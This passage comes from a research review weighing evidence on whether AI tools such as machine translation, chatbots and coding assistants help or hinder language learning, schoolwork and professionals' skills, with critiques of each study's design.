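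Lee and Kang reply that pupils with two 45-minute English lessons a week would hardly have improved so much in a few weeks without the translator. That is a fair answer to the idea that ordinary lessons explain the gain, but it doesn't rule out an effect from other parts of the study, in which pupils wrote the same essay repeatedly and learned from a version their teacher had corrected.

With Google Translate, these pupils could write about someone they admired and see how to say it in English, which their lessons had not let them do. In earlier years their writing tests had consisted of filling in blanks, because most of them could not write a paragraph. For beginners like these, the translation may have served as a worked example, so a dictionary might not have been better, but nobody tested this.

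Kang, in *The effects of machine translation (MT) use on the writing quality* (2026), followed 130 Korean university students through a general English course. They wrote essays without machine translation in the first and last classes and four essays with it in between. By the last class, students at all three ability levels wrote more accurately and fluently. The advanced students also improved their vocabulary, and the weakest group wrote more complex sentences. The middle group gained least. There is no obvious reason for this, and some unevenness across three groups and four measures is likely by chance.

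All 130 students used translation while taking an English course, which could itself have improved their English. The study shows that four translated essays did not stop students from improving during the course, but it can't show whether they would have improved more if they had written those essays themselves.

Lo (2025), in *Neural machine translation in EFL classrooms*, partly avoided this problem by testing legal vocabulary, which learners of English rarely meet elsewhere. The learners translated a text themselves, compared their version with the software's and edited it. Lo then tested their memory of the new words immediately and again after a delay. On both tests, the stronger learners remembered about as many words as they had used correctly while editing. The weaker learners did well on the immediate test but had lost most of the benefit by the delayed one.

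The words were new to the learners, so ordinary practice probably doesn't explain what they remembered. But Lo compared stronger learners with weaker ones, which can't show whether translation taught the words better than a dictionary would have. Learners using a dictionary have to notice which word they are missing, whereas a translated text already contains it. The difference between the two groups fits Bjork and Bjork's idea of storage strength, because the stronger learners had more English to connect the new words to. It also suggests that immediate tests can mislead, since the weaker learners seemed to have learned the words when tested right away.

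### Two randomised trials of chatbots

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students learn some Esperanto, an invented language with deliberately regular grammar. According to Contractor and Reyes, students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson and then about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another could use ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on how to use it for learning. Everyone then took a 15-question exam without AI and earned money for doing well.

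Neither ChatGPT group did measurably better or worse than the group without it. Contractor and Reyes put the differences at 0.04 SD in favour of unrestricted ChatGPT and 0.12 SD against ChatGPT with advice, both less than a quarter of one exam question. With roughly 190 students in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.3 SD but could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. A loss as big as the one Shen and Tamkin found among programmers looks very unlikely in this setting.

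Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well on the exam as students without it. They therefore seem to have learned about as much from the chatbot as they would have from the questions they skipped. But they took the exam in the same session, probably too early for the benefits of retrieval practice to show, so it could have missed a loss that would have appeared by the following week.

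The students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them but did worse on the exam. Lehmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern among students learning Python. Franco and colleagues treat their finding as exploratory, and their students chose for themselves whether to paste. The written advice reduced pasting but did not raise exam scores, which gives reason to doubt that pasting was the main cause of the low marks.

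The effects also differed between students. Women with high grades gained most from ChatGPT with advice, and they pasted least. The effects were weaker for men and for students with lower grades, and in some cases negative. Franco and colleagues worry that chatbots may widen existing gaps. However, results for subgroups are less reliable than the overall result, because each subgroup has fewer people and comparing several makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance.

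De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a more encouraging result from Benin City in Nigeria. First-year pupils at nine state senior secondary schools, typically aged 15, could sign up for an after-school English programme, and a lottery decided who got a place. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt telling the model to act as a tutor, then walked round the room to keep pupils on task. The prompts drew partly on Bjork's desirable difficulties, so that the model would question pupils and not simply give them answers.

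The lottery winners scored 0.24 SD higher on a final multiple-choice English test and 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material. The exam result is more impressive because the school set the exam independently of the programme. Pupils who had done well before gained more, as did those who came to more sessions.

The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, though, so the programme's effect includes the effect of up to 18 more hours of teacher-supervised English. On average, pupils attended about 72% of the sessions, or 13 hours, and 13 extra hours with a textbook and a teacher might have helped too. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that raised Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months with older teaching software. That programme took longer, but it shows that gains of this size don't require a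 language model.

Only about 64% of the lottery winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, so chance no longer fully determined who was in each group. To check how much this could matter, De Simone and colleagues dropped the highest scorers from the group with more test-takers until both groups had lost the same share of pupils. The effect remained positive. But without the largest school, which had a third of the pupils, the effect on the whole test, including questions on AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. On the other hand, some of the losers got into the sessions anyway, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

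De Simone and colleagues estimate that six weeks of the programme produced gains that normally take these pupils a year and a half to two years. The estimate is that large partly because scores rise slowly in ordinary classes. The researchers also calculate that a full school year could bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, but this assumes that later sessions would help as much as early ones. Nobody has tried a full year, and the gains could shrink as the novelty wears off.

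The results in Nottingham and Benin City probably differ largely because of study time. Time with the chatbot replaced other study in Nottingham but came on top of school in Benin City, where the prepared requests and the teachers also made it harder to delegate. Together the trials suggest that a chatbot can be part of an effective English programme, and that half an hour with a chatbot on its own neither helps nor harms people much.

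Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomised studies of AI and learning among students, mostly in medicine, programming, mathematics and other sciences. Only the trials in Nottingham and Benin City were about languages, and neither directly tested what happens when learners have a model translate for them. One used a 15-question exam and the other a multiple-choice exam, both very different tasks from writing to a landlord.

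### Speaking

Chatbots could plausibly help most with speaking. A shy learner can talk to one for an hour without embarrassment, and it won't switch to English to be polite. But the learner has to keep the conversation going. *ChatGPT is useful for learning languages* (2025), an account of research at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona on Chinese students of Spanish, reports that the vast majority asked no follow-up question after ChatGPT's first answer. Using a chatbot this way, like a dictionary, gives little conversation practice.

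The experiments on speaking are small. Köhncke (2025), in *The impact of using ChatGPT in foreign language acquisition*, ran a pilot with 17 students of German that covered reading, listening, writing and speaking. *Mediating oral communication with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a quasi-experiment on rehearsing spoken English with the chatbot, in which 68 undergraduates were not assigned to groups purely by chance. Even a randomised trial with two groups of 34 would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.7 SD, nearly three times the gain in Benin City. Studies of this size can help researchers design a larger trial but can't settle whether conversation practice with a chatbot works.

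There seems to be no trial of learners using a phone to interpret for them. Someone who moves to Seville and uses an interpreting app at the bank and the doctor's surgery misses hundreds of short, stressful conversations of the kind that taught many immigrants to speak. But they may also go to places and meet people they would otherwise have avoided, and pick up some Spanish from hearing the app. Either effect could be larger, and the essay studies can't show which, because writing an essay, unlike having a conversation, gives the learner time to stop and think.

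### Learning over months and years

The longest of these experiments lasted six months and shows how hard they are to run. *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, followed 24 international students who had recently arrived in the United States. All of them had Microsoft Editor, which suggests corrections. A randomly chosen group also had Copilot and got a monthly email encouraging them to use it. Every month the students wrote an English essay, reported how they had used AI, and took a vocabulary test in which they judged whether strings of letters were real English words.

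Only 15 students remained at the end, and the random assignment had no detectable effect on how much they used either kind of tool. Students already had their own chatbots, and the researchers could not stop anyone from using them, so the study did not really compare people with and without AI. Over the six months, the students' essays became more fluent and better developed but no more accurate, and their vocabulary scores barely changed.

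The students' scores were unrelated to how often they used AI. Those who said they analysed the suggestions and compared them with their own wording scored higher than those who said they skimmed and accepted them. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from 15 people's descriptions of their own habits, and students with better English may find it easier to analyse a suggestion. Li and colleagues list the small sample and the uncontrolled use of AI among the study's limitations.

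A trial of translation would run into the same trouble, since students in the group without a translator could open one on their phones. Researchers could instead randomise whole classes, or randomise how students use a translator rather than whether they have one, and test everyone a year later with an unassisted exam that includes a conversation. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the evidence on general proficiency covers weeks or months, while reaching a comfortable level in a language usually takes years. That evidence also doesn't address whether people forget a language they once spoke well.

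## What happens over years, and to people who already have the skill?

People forget a foreign language that they stop using, but most of the loss comes in the first few years, and much of the knowledge is never lost. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or college up to 50 years earlier. Most of them had hardly used it since. Scores fell steeply for three to six years after the last course, stayed roughly level for as long as 30 years, and then declined again. Bahrick called the knowledge that survived *permastore*.

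How much Spanish people retained depended mainly on how much they had learned, judging by their courses and grades. It also depended on the type of test, because people could still recognise many words that they could no longer produce. Someone who stops using Spanish will therefore struggle to write a letter long before they struggle to read one. Bahrick compared people who had stopped at different times, rather than following the same people for 50 years, and adjusted for their courses and grades, so the curve is partly a product of that adjustment.

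Forgotten material is also quicker to learn again, as Bjork and Bjork's idea of storage strength predicts. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this with lists of nonsense syllables in 1885. Hansen, Umeda and McKinney (2002) found that former missionaries who had once spoken Japanese or Korean relearned forgotten words faster than they learned new ones.

Practical skills fade too, usually starting with the mental parts. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 53 studies of skill decay and found that people who had gone more than a year without practice did about 1.4 SD worse than at the end of their training. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research showing that airline pilots, whose planes fly themselves for much of the journey, get worse at the flying skills they rarely practise, especially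 navigation and remembering procedures. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo describes accountants who had relied on automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A programmer who delegates for years still reads code and decides what to ask for, much like someone who reads Spanish newspapers but never speaks the language. If the comparison holds, these findings suggest that the programmer would stay fairly good at following a program but get worse at writing one from scratch, and would recover quickly if they had been good at it before. Nobody has tested this prediction on programmers, and Bahrick's students are an imperfect guide to people with ten years of daily practice.

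### Thirty months of homework and exams

Learners have less skill to lose, but the practice they skip may add up. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12, at nine schools in one county, over 30 months. Their data included marks for homework and monthly closed-book exams, and the time each assignment took, as recorded by a digital platform. In a June 2025 survey, the pupils reported when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey.

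Nobody assigned the pupils to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in marks. For a pupil who started in March 2024, for example, they took the change in marks since February and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never started. The average of these differences is the effect of starting, provided that both groups' marks would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The two groups' marks were almost identical until the month of adoption, which supports this assumption.

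Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were up by 18% of the average mark, and an assignment that had taken 64 minutes took about 45. Their exam marks were down by 20%. Losses built up more slowly on the entrance exams for senior high school and university, which cover several years of work. They reached 24% and 18%, respectively, only for pupils who had used AI for two years or more. Strömberg and colleagues point out that these exams include material from before the pupils started using AI. The pupils seem to have retained that material, so the pattern looks more like missed learning than forgetting.

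Some pupils lost far more than others:

| Pupils compared | Fall in monthly exam marks |
|---|---|
| Grades 7–9 / grades 10–12 | 24% / 17% |
| Highest third by earlier marks / lowest third | 24% / 16% |
| Boys / girls | 21.6% / 18.4% |
| AI for five or more hours a week / up to one hour | 30% / 5% |

Boys lost more mainly because they reported using AI for longer. Strömberg and colleagues also stress that the strongest pupils lost most, but much of that gap may come from expressing every loss as a percentage of the average mark for all pupils. With scores spread as widely as theirs, if every pupil lost a fifth of their own marks, the top third would lose about 23% of the average mark and the bottom third about 17%. That is close to what they found, so strong and weak pupils may have lost about the same share of their own marks.

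The losses also varied by subject, at 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in mathematics and the sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. English was one of the subjects for which pupils used AI most (55% reported it), so low use doesn't explain its below-average loss.

Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, which was quicker than even the fastest pupils without AI. They got high homework marks but did badly in exams, as one would expect if a chatbot did the work. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks. The pupils chose how to work, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not have the same effect.

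A fall of 1.4 SD is very large for education research. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes notes that it is more than four times the gain from the tutoring programme in Nigeria. The figure is large partly because averaging marks across subjects narrows their spread. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. Demombynes also suggests that some pupils may have turned to AI after an upheaval at home, such as a parent leaving to work elsewhere, which would have hurt their marks anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who were not using AI had a fall this large within six months. Upheavals are therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss.

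The effect is also oddly large, given that the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of the pupils' study week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils probably also delegated smaller tasks that the platform didn't record, and learned less in class because they had practised less. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. Pupils also reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later. The study gives good reason to believe that unsupervised use harmed these pupils' learning, but the size of the loss will be much less certain until someone repeats the study elsewhere.

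*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. It compares word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are not. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school pupils and 9% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in Grade 5. The difference between the two types of problem vanished when someone supervised the college students, so they hadn't simply become faster at word problems.

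### Eight years of programming contests

Programmers who practise for competitions leave unusually detailed records. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where people solve programming puzzles for practice and compete in timed contests. Contest results determine each user's rating, which, as in chess, measures their skill relative to other users.

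The site does not record whether anyone uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people submitted their practice solutions. People working alone typically submit a program, find the bug when it fails and try again, while people who paste in a model's program often succeed at once or can't quickly repair code they didn't write. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into a single score: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

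Yao then compared each user's average rating before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for their initial skill. Among users who had not reached either of two elite contests, those whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer points, or about 6% of the average gain of 300. These users were still improving, and the rating only compares them with others, so the result describes slower growth, not loss of skill.

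The elite contests were the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants can't use AI in the finals of either. Among the Codeforces users who reached these contests, AI-like practice had no detectable link with rating growth. Yao's explanation is that people who had a model do their practice could not get through qualifying rounds without it, so those who remained had mostly used AI to practise harder. In the ICPC finals, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with slightly better team scores among those who had started competing since mid-2021. A typical difference in this shift corresponded to 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

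Other explanations are possible. Elite contestants often have coaches and teammates, so their progress may depend less on how they practise alone. They were also more likely than other users to drop out of the analysis because they had stopped practising. When Yao included less active users, AI-like practice was associated with slower growth among the elite too. The ICPC result is based on only 67 people from the newest group, and it is statistically significant under some methods but not others.

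The study's biggest weakness is that Yao never observed anyone using AI. People's habits did not change suddenly when ChatGPT appeared. The shift between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where a model was less likely to get the answer right first time, and smallest on easy ones. A general change in how people practise could explain these patterns just as well as AI use could. But AI-like habits had almost no link with rating growth among people who began competing before 2019, and a link about six times as strong among those who began after GitHub Copilot's launch in 2021, as one would expect if the score picked up AI use. The study is suggestive evidence that delegating slows programmers' progress over years, and the effect it suggests is small.

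Yao compares this with chess, where computers arrived much earlier. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think of their own moves.

### Professionals tested without their tools

The best-known measurement of professionals getting worse comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software recognises images and is not a language model. Because doctors used it only on some days, Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations done without it before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three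 months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were already skilled. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed, that it is unclear how the centres chose who had an examination without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season might matter. Some differences can't explain the fall. For example, there were more men in the later period, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas.

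Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a growth, especially when they were still doing examinations without help. The researchers suggest that clinicians become less motivated and focused when they have to work without AI. Someone used to a machine pointing things out may look less carefully. The result for the patient is the same, but a change in attention should be much easier to reverse than forgetting.

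A later type of study avoids some of these problems by taking the software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on 13 doctors who did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using it. The seven inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after were practically the same. These doctors therefore seem to have neither gained nor lost much skill, though with so few of them a moderate change in either direction is possible. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on skill loss in colonoscopy inconsistent.

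Lawyers have done better. Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, some of whom got an AI tool for three months. According to The Signal, a newsletter, those with the tool wrote better work while they had it, and still did 0.32 standard deviations better than the control group on a later task without it. The researchers planned for markers not to know who had used AI, according to their AEA RCT Registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

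The gain in work done without AI came mostly from the senior lawyers, who did 0.45 SD better than seniors in the control group. The juniors had no clear average gain, but as Yao describes, they were more likely than juniors in the control group to do either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster and took the place of learning for others. They suggest that a lawyer may need a foundation of expertise to turn AI's help into lasting skill. A senior lawyer who reads a draft can see why one claim is stronger than another, while a junior may see only that the draft looks professional. However, the trial varied access to AI, not the lawyers' expertise, so other differences between seniors and juniors could also explain the result.

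Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call-centre assistant that suggested replies to customers' messages, and found that it helped new and less skilled workers most. During outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Outages are a good test because workers can't predict or choose them. However, speed is only part of the job, and customer support is a field where newer workers can learn a great deal by reading experienced colleagues' answers. We can infer little from this finding about people who were already among the best.

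Professionals became worse at working without their tool in one study and better in two, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell why. The doctors' software looked for something they already knew how to find, while the lawyers and call-centre workers saw good examples of work they could learn to imitate. If this difference explains the results, a coding assistant could either strengthen or weaken an experienced programmer's skills, since it can both show them unfamiliar techniques and write routine code for them.

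### Programmers, translators and the fear of losing a skill

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures measure worry, so they can't show whether anyone's skill has declined or by how much. Some respondents will have read about the Polish doctors, which could have affected their answers. Professionals may also be no better than students at judging their own skill, particularly if they seldom work without AI.

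No study seems to have directly measured whether experienced programmers lose the ability to program after using AI for a long time. Lenharo's article discusses Shen and Tamkin's trial, alongside the Polish study, as evidence that AI is eroding skills, but the trial measured how well developers learned a library that was new to all of them, not whether they lost skills they already had. Yao's users were competitors practising puzzles, whereas most professional programming consists of changing large existing systems, which requires different abilities.

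Such a measurement is harder to make each year. A programmer's recent work can't serve as a test, because the model may have written it, and few companies have records of how well their staff programmed alone before the tools arrived. Outages could help, as they did in the call centre. When a coding assistant fails for a few hours, a company could compare its programmers' output during the outage with their output before they had the assistant. But programmers can switch to a rival assistant or wait for the tool to come back, so the result would need careful checking.

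Many translators now spend much of their time post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. No study seems to have tested their unaided translation before and after years of this. Post-editing still makes them read both languages closely, but it removes most of the work of finding the words, which is the ability that faded first among Bahrick's former students of Spanish. A translator with 20 years' experience knows far more than those students did and will probably lose that knowledge slowly, if at all. Someone who starts out by post-editing may never build up that knowledge, so the junior lawyers are a better comparison for them.

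## Does the effect depend on how the learner uses the model?

In an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, those who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave them answers did worse on the exam than pupils without AI, while those whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as pupils without AI (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In autumn 2023, the pupils had a lecture on a topic, practised it, and then took an exam without help, according to *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself*, an essay that discusses the experiment. During practice, some pupils could ask GPT-4 anything, while others had a tutor built on the same model that withheld answers and gave hints that teachers had designed.

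Tsipursky reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

Contractor and Reyes put the exam loss at 0.19 SD, which sounds smaller than 17%. By their figures, pupils without AI averaged only about 30 marks out of 100, so the five marks that the chatbot's users lost were a sixth of what they would have scored. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on how pupils did alone in the exam (−0.01 SD). We can't tell from the experiment whether withholding the answers or adding the teachers' hints prevented the loss. A learner at home can ask a chatbot to withhold the answer, but won't usually have a teacher's hints for each exercise.

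### After the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues studied what people do in the minutes after they lose an assistant that answers everything. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

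This experiment had a serious flaw in how it excluded people. To leave out those who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members while the other group kept its own, which would make the assistant look harmful even if it had no effect.

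The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone did three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and Liu and colleagues used those problems to decide whom to exclude, removing about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same moment as the assistant. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading-comprehension questions.

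| Results without the assistant | Solved: had AI earlier / never had it | Skipped: had AI earlier / never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

After the flaw was fixed, the gap in fractions solved fell from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, and the gap in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance. The reading experiment found larger gaps, but its analysis included only 168 people. The second experiment gives the best estimate for fractions because it was the largest and had the fairest comparison.

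People are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so a loss of skill is an unlikely explanation. The people with the assistant had probably practised less, and some were less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either idea or check whether the effect lasted as long as an hour.

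In the second experiment, people with the assistant also reported how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved without it | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

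The 61% who mostly asked for answers account for the whole loss. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the assistant, which matches the Turkish result.

But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 37 people who ignored it (third row of the table) had in effect the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 12 points more. The assistant can't have caused that, so these people were probably more able or more determined, or were lucky, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less determined from the start, in which case the table exaggerates the harm of asking for them.

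### A model of why delegating reduces learning

Contractor and Reyes gave all their students the same 35 minutes to study a topic and write about it, so AI could change how much they learned but not how long they worked. About 70% of those with access to ChatGPT used it. The gain on the first unassisted test was 0.28 SD, or about 7 points above the control group's 56%, and the gain a week later was 0.21 SD, or about 4 points. The students who had had access also wrote better essays without AI a week later, by 0.24 SD.

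These gains are less certain than they look. If AI had no effect, a gap as large as the one on the later test would still arise about 7% of the time. Some students also broke the rules by looking things up during the first test, and this was more common among those who had been allowed AI. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Excluding those identified in the supervisors' notes instead reduces it to 0.24 SD. Nobody seems to have broken the rules on the test a week later.

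Contractor and Reyes use a simple mathematical model to explain their results. In it, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing, both of which produce knowledge. The quality of the essay depends on writing effort and on what the student knows. The student cares about both knowledge and the essay, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *r* be the effort spent on research and *w* the effort spent on writing. Suppose knowledge is *K* = *r* + *w*, essay quality is *Q* = *w* + *K*, and the student values a unit of each equally. The burden of effort is (*r*² + *w*²)/2, so the burden of the next unit of either activity equals the number of units already spent on it. A unit of research adds one to knowledge and therefore one to quality, so it is worth 2, and the student stops at *r* = 2. A unit of writing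 adds one to knowledge and two to quality, so it is worth 3, and the student stops at *w* = 3. The student ends up with *K* = 5 and *Q* = 8.

In the model, AI can either tutor the student or write the essay. As a tutor, it increases the knowledge the student gains from each unit of research, say to one and a half units. Research is then worth more, so the student also does more of it. If AI writes the essay instead, nothing the student does can improve the essay. Research and writing are then worth only the knowledge they bring, so the student does less of both.

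| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI as a tutor | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI as a tutor, and AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

In the last row, the tutor helps, but it doesn't make up for the effort the student no longer has a reason to spend. With these numbers, the tutor would have to double what each unit of research teaches for a student who delegates the essay to learn as much as one without AI.

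In the model, a student delegates when doing so is worth more to them than writing the essay. Without a tutor, writing the essay gives this student 5 units of knowledge and an essay of quality 8, minus 6.5 for effort, for a total of 6.5. Delegating gives 2 units of knowledge, minus 1 for effort, plus the quality of the AI's essay. The student therefore does better by delegating whenever the AI's essay has a quality above 5.5, even though their own would have been an 8. A student who values knowledge more will need a better AI essay before delegating. As language models improve, more students will have a reason to delegate, and those who don't will have a better tutor.

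Students with AI learned more on average, so Contractor and Reyes's model implies that the gain from tutoring outweighed the loss from delegating. But they built the model to explain that result, so the result doesn't test it. A better test is whether the benefits of delegating disappear when students have to work alone while the benefits of tutoring last, as the model predicts.

### How long the delegators' advantage lasted

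To check this prediction, a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted them by type of use. The table gives each group's lead over the control group, in standard deviations:

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |
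| Tutoring | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |

The students who delegated handed in by far the best essays, but their lead was gone a week later. We would expect that under almost any theory, because a detector classed 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-written. It matters more whether they ended up knowing less than students who had never had AI, but seven students are too few to tell. Their true result on the later test could be anywhere from about 1 SD below that of the students without AI to 0.5 SD above it.

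It isn't clear who the delegators were. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it counted 18 delegators. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, though here the delegators weren't the weakest. They got 43% of the questions right on a short test before studying, compared with 27% for the students who used it as a tutor.

The 20 students who delegated and asked for explanations did at least as well on the tests as those who only asked for explanations. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the few developers who had the assistant write code and then asked about it also did well. Perhaps delegating does little harm to learners who then study what the model produced.

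A larger experiment suggests the same about effort. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, and randomly gave some an assistant running on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised the quality of their work by 1.2 SD among people with less education and 0.8 SD among those with more. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 SD.

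Cruces and colleagues then grouped the people with the assistant by how heavily they relied on it and how much time and effort they put in. Heavy users did well on the task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. The study did not randomise effort, though, and people who work hard on one task probably work hard on the next.

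The mathematics platform described earlier, where students now spend less time on word problems, provides weaker evidence on a larger scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also analysed 6,698 answers from supervised sittings of the platform's college placement test. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the fall could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a success rate of 75% to about 69%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were asking a chatbot. The records don't show who used AI, but it is hard to think of another change that would lower scores on word problems only on supervised tests.

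### Steering learners towards tutoring

In most of these studies, people chose how to use the model, so the best evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen learners towards using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, including the Turkish one, the steered learners did better on later tests than those who had the same model without guidance.

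*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest gain. American undergraduates studied slides on construction, a subject new to them. One group then kept studying the slides, one asked a chatbot its own questions, and one used the chatbot with five set prompts. For each concept, students in the third group asked for a short explanation, the two or three most important points, a real-world example, a similar concept that students often confuse with it, and the most important misconception about it. On a test immediately afterwards, the group with set prompts averaged 18.9 out of 27, compared with 15.7 for free chat and 15.4 for slides.

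Nearly all the reliable gain came from questions where students had to explain something. The differences on the multiple-choice questions could have been due to chance. Students who chatted freely did no better than those who reread the slides, so access to the chatbot did little by itself.

Hou and colleagues based the prompts on the theory that people learn by organising ideas for themselves. But the prompts ask the chatbot to do the organising, and the students mainly had to read the results. The gain may have come from covering each concept thoroughly, in a form that suited the test, which is a more modest benefit than the theory describes. The experiment was also small, and they dropped 24 of the 119 students because of missing answers (12 from the slide group, 8 from the group with set prompts and 4 from the free-chat group). The gap of 0.78 SD between set prompts and free chat is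 probably an overestimate.

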